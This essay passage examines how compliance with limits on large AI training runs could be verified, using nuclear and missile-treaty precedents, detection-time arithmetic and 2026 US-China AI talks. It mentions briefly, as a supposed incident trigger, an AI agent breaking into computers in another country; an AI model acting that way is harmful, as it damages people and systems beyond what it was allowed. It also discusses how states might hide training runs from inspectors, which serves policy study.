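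A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar operators, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. If an agency collects training schedules, it should make sure the staff who investigate suspicious power use can see them.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides exchanged lists of missiles and sites, then let each other's inspectors check them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes inspections at a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, its longest-running example. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, to make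 sure none carried the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

The inspectors at Votkinsk couldn't tour the missile factory. The factory still made a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20 from the outside, so the inspectors could X-ray part of a missile inside its container, which was enough to tell the two apart. AI researchers are trying to design equally narrow checks for training runs, but it's harder to find one small measurement that separates a permitted model from a forbidden one.

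### Iran and the date of a decision

The closest existing rule to one requiring advance notice of a training run comes from nuclear safeguards, the system in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The original version of the rule, Code 3.1, normally required a state to submit design information about a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA introduced Modified Code 3.1, which requires the information as soon as the state decides to build the plant.

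Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state couldn't do this on its own. On 21 September 2009, Iran told the agency that it was building an enrichment plant near Qom, now known as Fordow. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly announced the plant's existence and accused Iran of hiding it. Iran could argue that it had given notice early under the old rule, because no nuclear material was due at the plant within 180 days, but its notice was years late under the modified rule.

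The parties also disputed when Iran had decided to build the plant. Iran said it made the decision in the second half of 2007, a few months after it stopped applying the modified rule. But the IAEA obtained commercial satellite images that showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

A duty to report a training run as soon as a company "decides" on it would invite the same argument. The EU's two-week deadline has a similar weakness because it can start when a provider learns that a model will pass the threshold. A deadline would be easier to enforce if it started with an event an auditor can date, such as the reservation of chips or approval of the budget. The Iranian case also suggests that a treaty should specify how a party can leave a notice rule and require it to report everything it has already planned before leaving.

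### Detecting a three-month run in time

The IAEA aims for timely detection, which means discovering a diversion before the state can turn the material into a bomb and while others can still respond. Its goal is to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that hasn't been in a reactor, which a state could turn into bomb parts within weeks. The goal is three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

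A training run has to satisfy a similar condition:

time until the next check + time to confirm + time to respond < time until the harm is hard to reverse

Take the hypothetical run on 100,000 chips, which does about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Suppose inspectors need 14 days to confirm a violation, and governments need another 14 days to agree on a response and stop the run. In the worst case, the run starts just after a check:

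| How often inspectors check | Day on which the run stops | Training compute by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 29 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Every 30 days | 58 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Every 90 days | Too late, because the run has finished | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Even with daily checks, the run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, almost entirely because it continues for four weeks after the first alarm. Better sensors would hardly change that. It would help more if the governments agreed in advance that the operator must stop the job after a confirmed alarm, while the governments argue about it.

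The available time will probably also shrink. If better methods cut the compute for a given capability by two thirds in a year (the same invented rate as before), the run would take 30 days on the same chips. A state could also start from a lawful model. If it had stopped training at a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and saved a checkpoint, it would already have done 29 days of the work and would need only 61 more.

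A violation detected late is also harder to remedy with AI than with nuclear material. Inspectors who discover that uranium is missing can demand it back and weigh it. But a state can copy a finished model's weights to another site in hours, and nobody could later prove that it had deleted every copy.

### When openness helps an attacker

A state may refuse inspections even if it plans to obey a treaty, because inspectors may learn things that would help an enemy attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A treaty needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that it endangers the observed state. When no level of openness meets both conditions, a treaty won't work, even though it would save both sides money.

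Coe and Vaynman test the idea on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. By their calculation, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because Saddam Hussein's government feared that they would help the United States attack it. The fear was reasonable, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that American spies had worked undercover on United Nations inspection teams.

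These cases are persuasive, but they can't show how often this was the only obstacle. States also refuse inspections because they want the weapons, and a state that intends to cheat will readily cite security concerns.

Inspections of AI facilities would probably add little to the danger of a physical attack, because the largest data centres are visible from space and an enemy can already find them. Theft is a bigger concern. An inspector who read a company's training code could take home methods with commercial and military value. The company would then lose its lead over competitors, and its government would lose an advantage over another state. In practice both would have to consent to inspections, and they may disagree. A company might accept strict inspections to keep its access to foreign customers, while its government forbids them.

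Inspections could also reveal how far behind a country is. If they showed that China's best model was over a year behind, American officials might relax, or they might press their advantage. If they showed that China was about to overtake, some officials would want to sabotage the run. Methods that let inspectors check a rule without seeing the code would reduce the danger of theft, but they would do less to hide a country's progress, since a rival could learn something about it even from a short answer such as "the run has passed 10²⁶ FLOP."

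In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that IAEA inspectors had visited for years. Other governments already knew where the plants were, so the inspectors hadn't revealed the locations. But a government asked to open its data centres will surely remember that years of inspections didn't protect those plants.

### Why states keep proof to themselves

A government that discovers a violation through espionage may decide not to reveal it. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain why in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). States often want to expose a rival's violation, but the evidence could show how they got it, and the rival could then find the agent or fix the leak. An international organisation can help if it can study the evidence and act on it without sharing it widely.

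Carnegie and Carson tested this using new data on the intelligence that states gave to the IAEA, along with all known cases of nuclear proliferation. After the agency improved its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the better protection, because the Cold War ended and inspectors gained new powers at around the same time. But the increase in sharing makes sense, since few intelligence agencies would give a source's information to an organization that might leak it.

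The end of the INF Treaty shows what can happen without a trusted recipient. Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it didn't name the missile until 2017 or describe how Russia had disguised the tests until late 2018. Russia denied the accusation and asked for proof, so anyone without access to the intelligence had to decide which government to believe. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

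The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose an agent in a Chinese laboratory told the United States that the laboratory had broken a limit on training. To prove it, American officials might have to release an internal message that only a dozen people had seen. China could deny the violation and look for the agent among those twelve.

Companies would face a commercial version of the dilemma. A cloud provider's billing records might show that a customer has passed a limit, but the provider could lose other customers if it hands the records over. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) extends its argument to trade and investment disputes, in which companies often hold the sensitive evidence. An agency for AI would therefore have to protect commercial secrets as carefully as intelligence. It would also have to convince the US government that the agency's Chinese staff wouldn't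 see American sources, and the Chinese government that the Americans hadn't invented those sources.

Carnegie and Carson warn that this arrangement gives well-informed states some hidden influence. An agency that relies on American tips will mostly investigate places the Americans want it to.

### Using intelligence and inspection together

Baker and colleagues list national intelligence as the last of six layers of verification, after security features in chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, and interviews. They call the layers largely independent. A state can use intelligence without permission, but it is more adversarial and harder for third parties to check.

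Independent layers add up quickly. If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a hidden run (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would catch it is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

But one trick can sometimes defeat several layers. Meters and network devices work only where somebody has installed them, so a state that trains in a secret building avoids both. Inspectors would then depend mainly on chip records, people and intelligence to find the building. In a declared data centre, by contrast, inspectors can use job records to tell whether a job is training or inference, which a satellite can't show.

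The INF Treaty combined disclosure with satellite monitoring. In the treaty's first years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to make certain mobile missiles at a base visible to satellites. The Soviet side had six hours to open the roofs and move the missiles into the open, and then had to leave them there for 12 hours. An AI treaty could similarly let each side ask the other to pause a named computing job briefly, and watch for the change from outside.

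Pairs of rival states have often agreed not to obstruct each other's monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined a database of 33 arms-control treaties and found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, such as satellites, and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two states. They think an AI treaty with many members should protect this kind of monitoring too. The protection would have to exclude hacking, because a hacker who gets into a laboratory to check its compliance can also steal a model's weights, while a satellite image of a cooling tower doesn't help anyone copy a model.

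Inspectors can also use intelligence to decide where to look. In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of two sites in North Korea that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The agency's own samples had already suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA demanded access, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nobody got to inspect the two sites properly, but the refusal was fairly strong evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues likewise argue that if a state won't cooperate with AI verification, others could presume a violation.

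Inspectors can also catch bad intelligence, though governments may ignore what they find. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and Britain claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA examined documents behind the claim and reported that they were forgeries. The war still began less than two weeks later.

Somebody also has to request an inspection. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states tend not to demand one from a country backed by a great power, so they suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. This would make inspections politically easier, but false alarms could cause many pointless visits, so an automatic request for the job records would be a better first step.

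### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but they haven't agreed to verify anything. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

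Later that month, after President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two almost identical statements, neither of which mentions training runs, compute or inspections.

The incident channel is the part that most resembles the 1988 agreement on missile launches. But it is for warning the other country after something has gone wrong, so it gives no notice of plans. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that it would probably cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country is a likely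 trigger.

Triolo also says that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. In the United States those rules come from states, so if a model trained in California caused an incident in Shanghai, California officials might have to tell the federal government before it could tell Beijing. By mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

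Bessent has also said he expects the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This exchange could help with verification later, because the two sides would need to agree on a test before either could check the other's results.

Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither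 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The two governments had scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November. It isn't clear from public reports whether that meeting produced anything.

Meanwhile, on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how a buyer used its chips, it might be able to sell more of them and forbid only the dangerous uses. That would give China a reason to accept inspections, though perhaps a weaker one than before. Bessent says that Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they can already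 buy with a licence, because China wants to build its own.

### The case that a treaty couldn't be verified

Some doubts are political. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Under a limit, the Americans would therefore have to give up part of their lead, and the Chinese their chance of closing it. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which is hard to reconcile with allowing foreign inspectors into Texas.

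The last step in Amodei's three-step plan for slowing AI development is coordination with authoritarian governments. He wants democracies to attempt it "to the extent this is possible" and to take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Other doubts are about the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth point out that the software that makes a weapon intelligent isn't visible from outside. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is hard to check for this reason. No satellite can show whether an officer made a decision or just clicked "approve" on a machine's recommendation, and neither army is likely to let the other read its command logs. A limit on large training runs is much easier to check, because training needs a lot of chips and electricity.

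Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a more general reason for pessimism in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread widely through the economy. Inspectors then have to look closely at many sites, which exposes many other secrets. AI fits this description about as well as any technology does. The problem may be smaller for frontier training, which, unlike AI in general, still happens at a fairly small number of very large sites.

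Andersson Sundén and colleagues support an AI treaty, but they identify practical problems that a sceptic could use. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspectorate would struggle to hire people who could spot well-hidden violations. The inspection rules for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work, but AI changes every six to 24 months, so rules for training runs might need rewriting before the first inspectors were ready to work.

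These are serious objections, but a treaty doesn't need perfect verification. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told senators in 1988 that verification was good enough if it could reveal a militarily significant violation in time for an effective response. By that standard, a treaty could still work despite a few small hidden training runs, provided they didn't produce a model that changed the balance between the two countries. Nobody can yet say how much hidden compute it would take to train such a model, but the amount will probably fall as training methods improve.

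Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other from destabilising AI projects because each could sabotage the other's. This needs no inspectors or consent, and secretly gathered knowledge can restrain both sides as long as each believes the other is watching. But it depends on accurate intelligence on both sides. A government as mistaken about its rival as the Allies were about Germany in 1943 could attack a data centre that wasn't doing anything dangerous.
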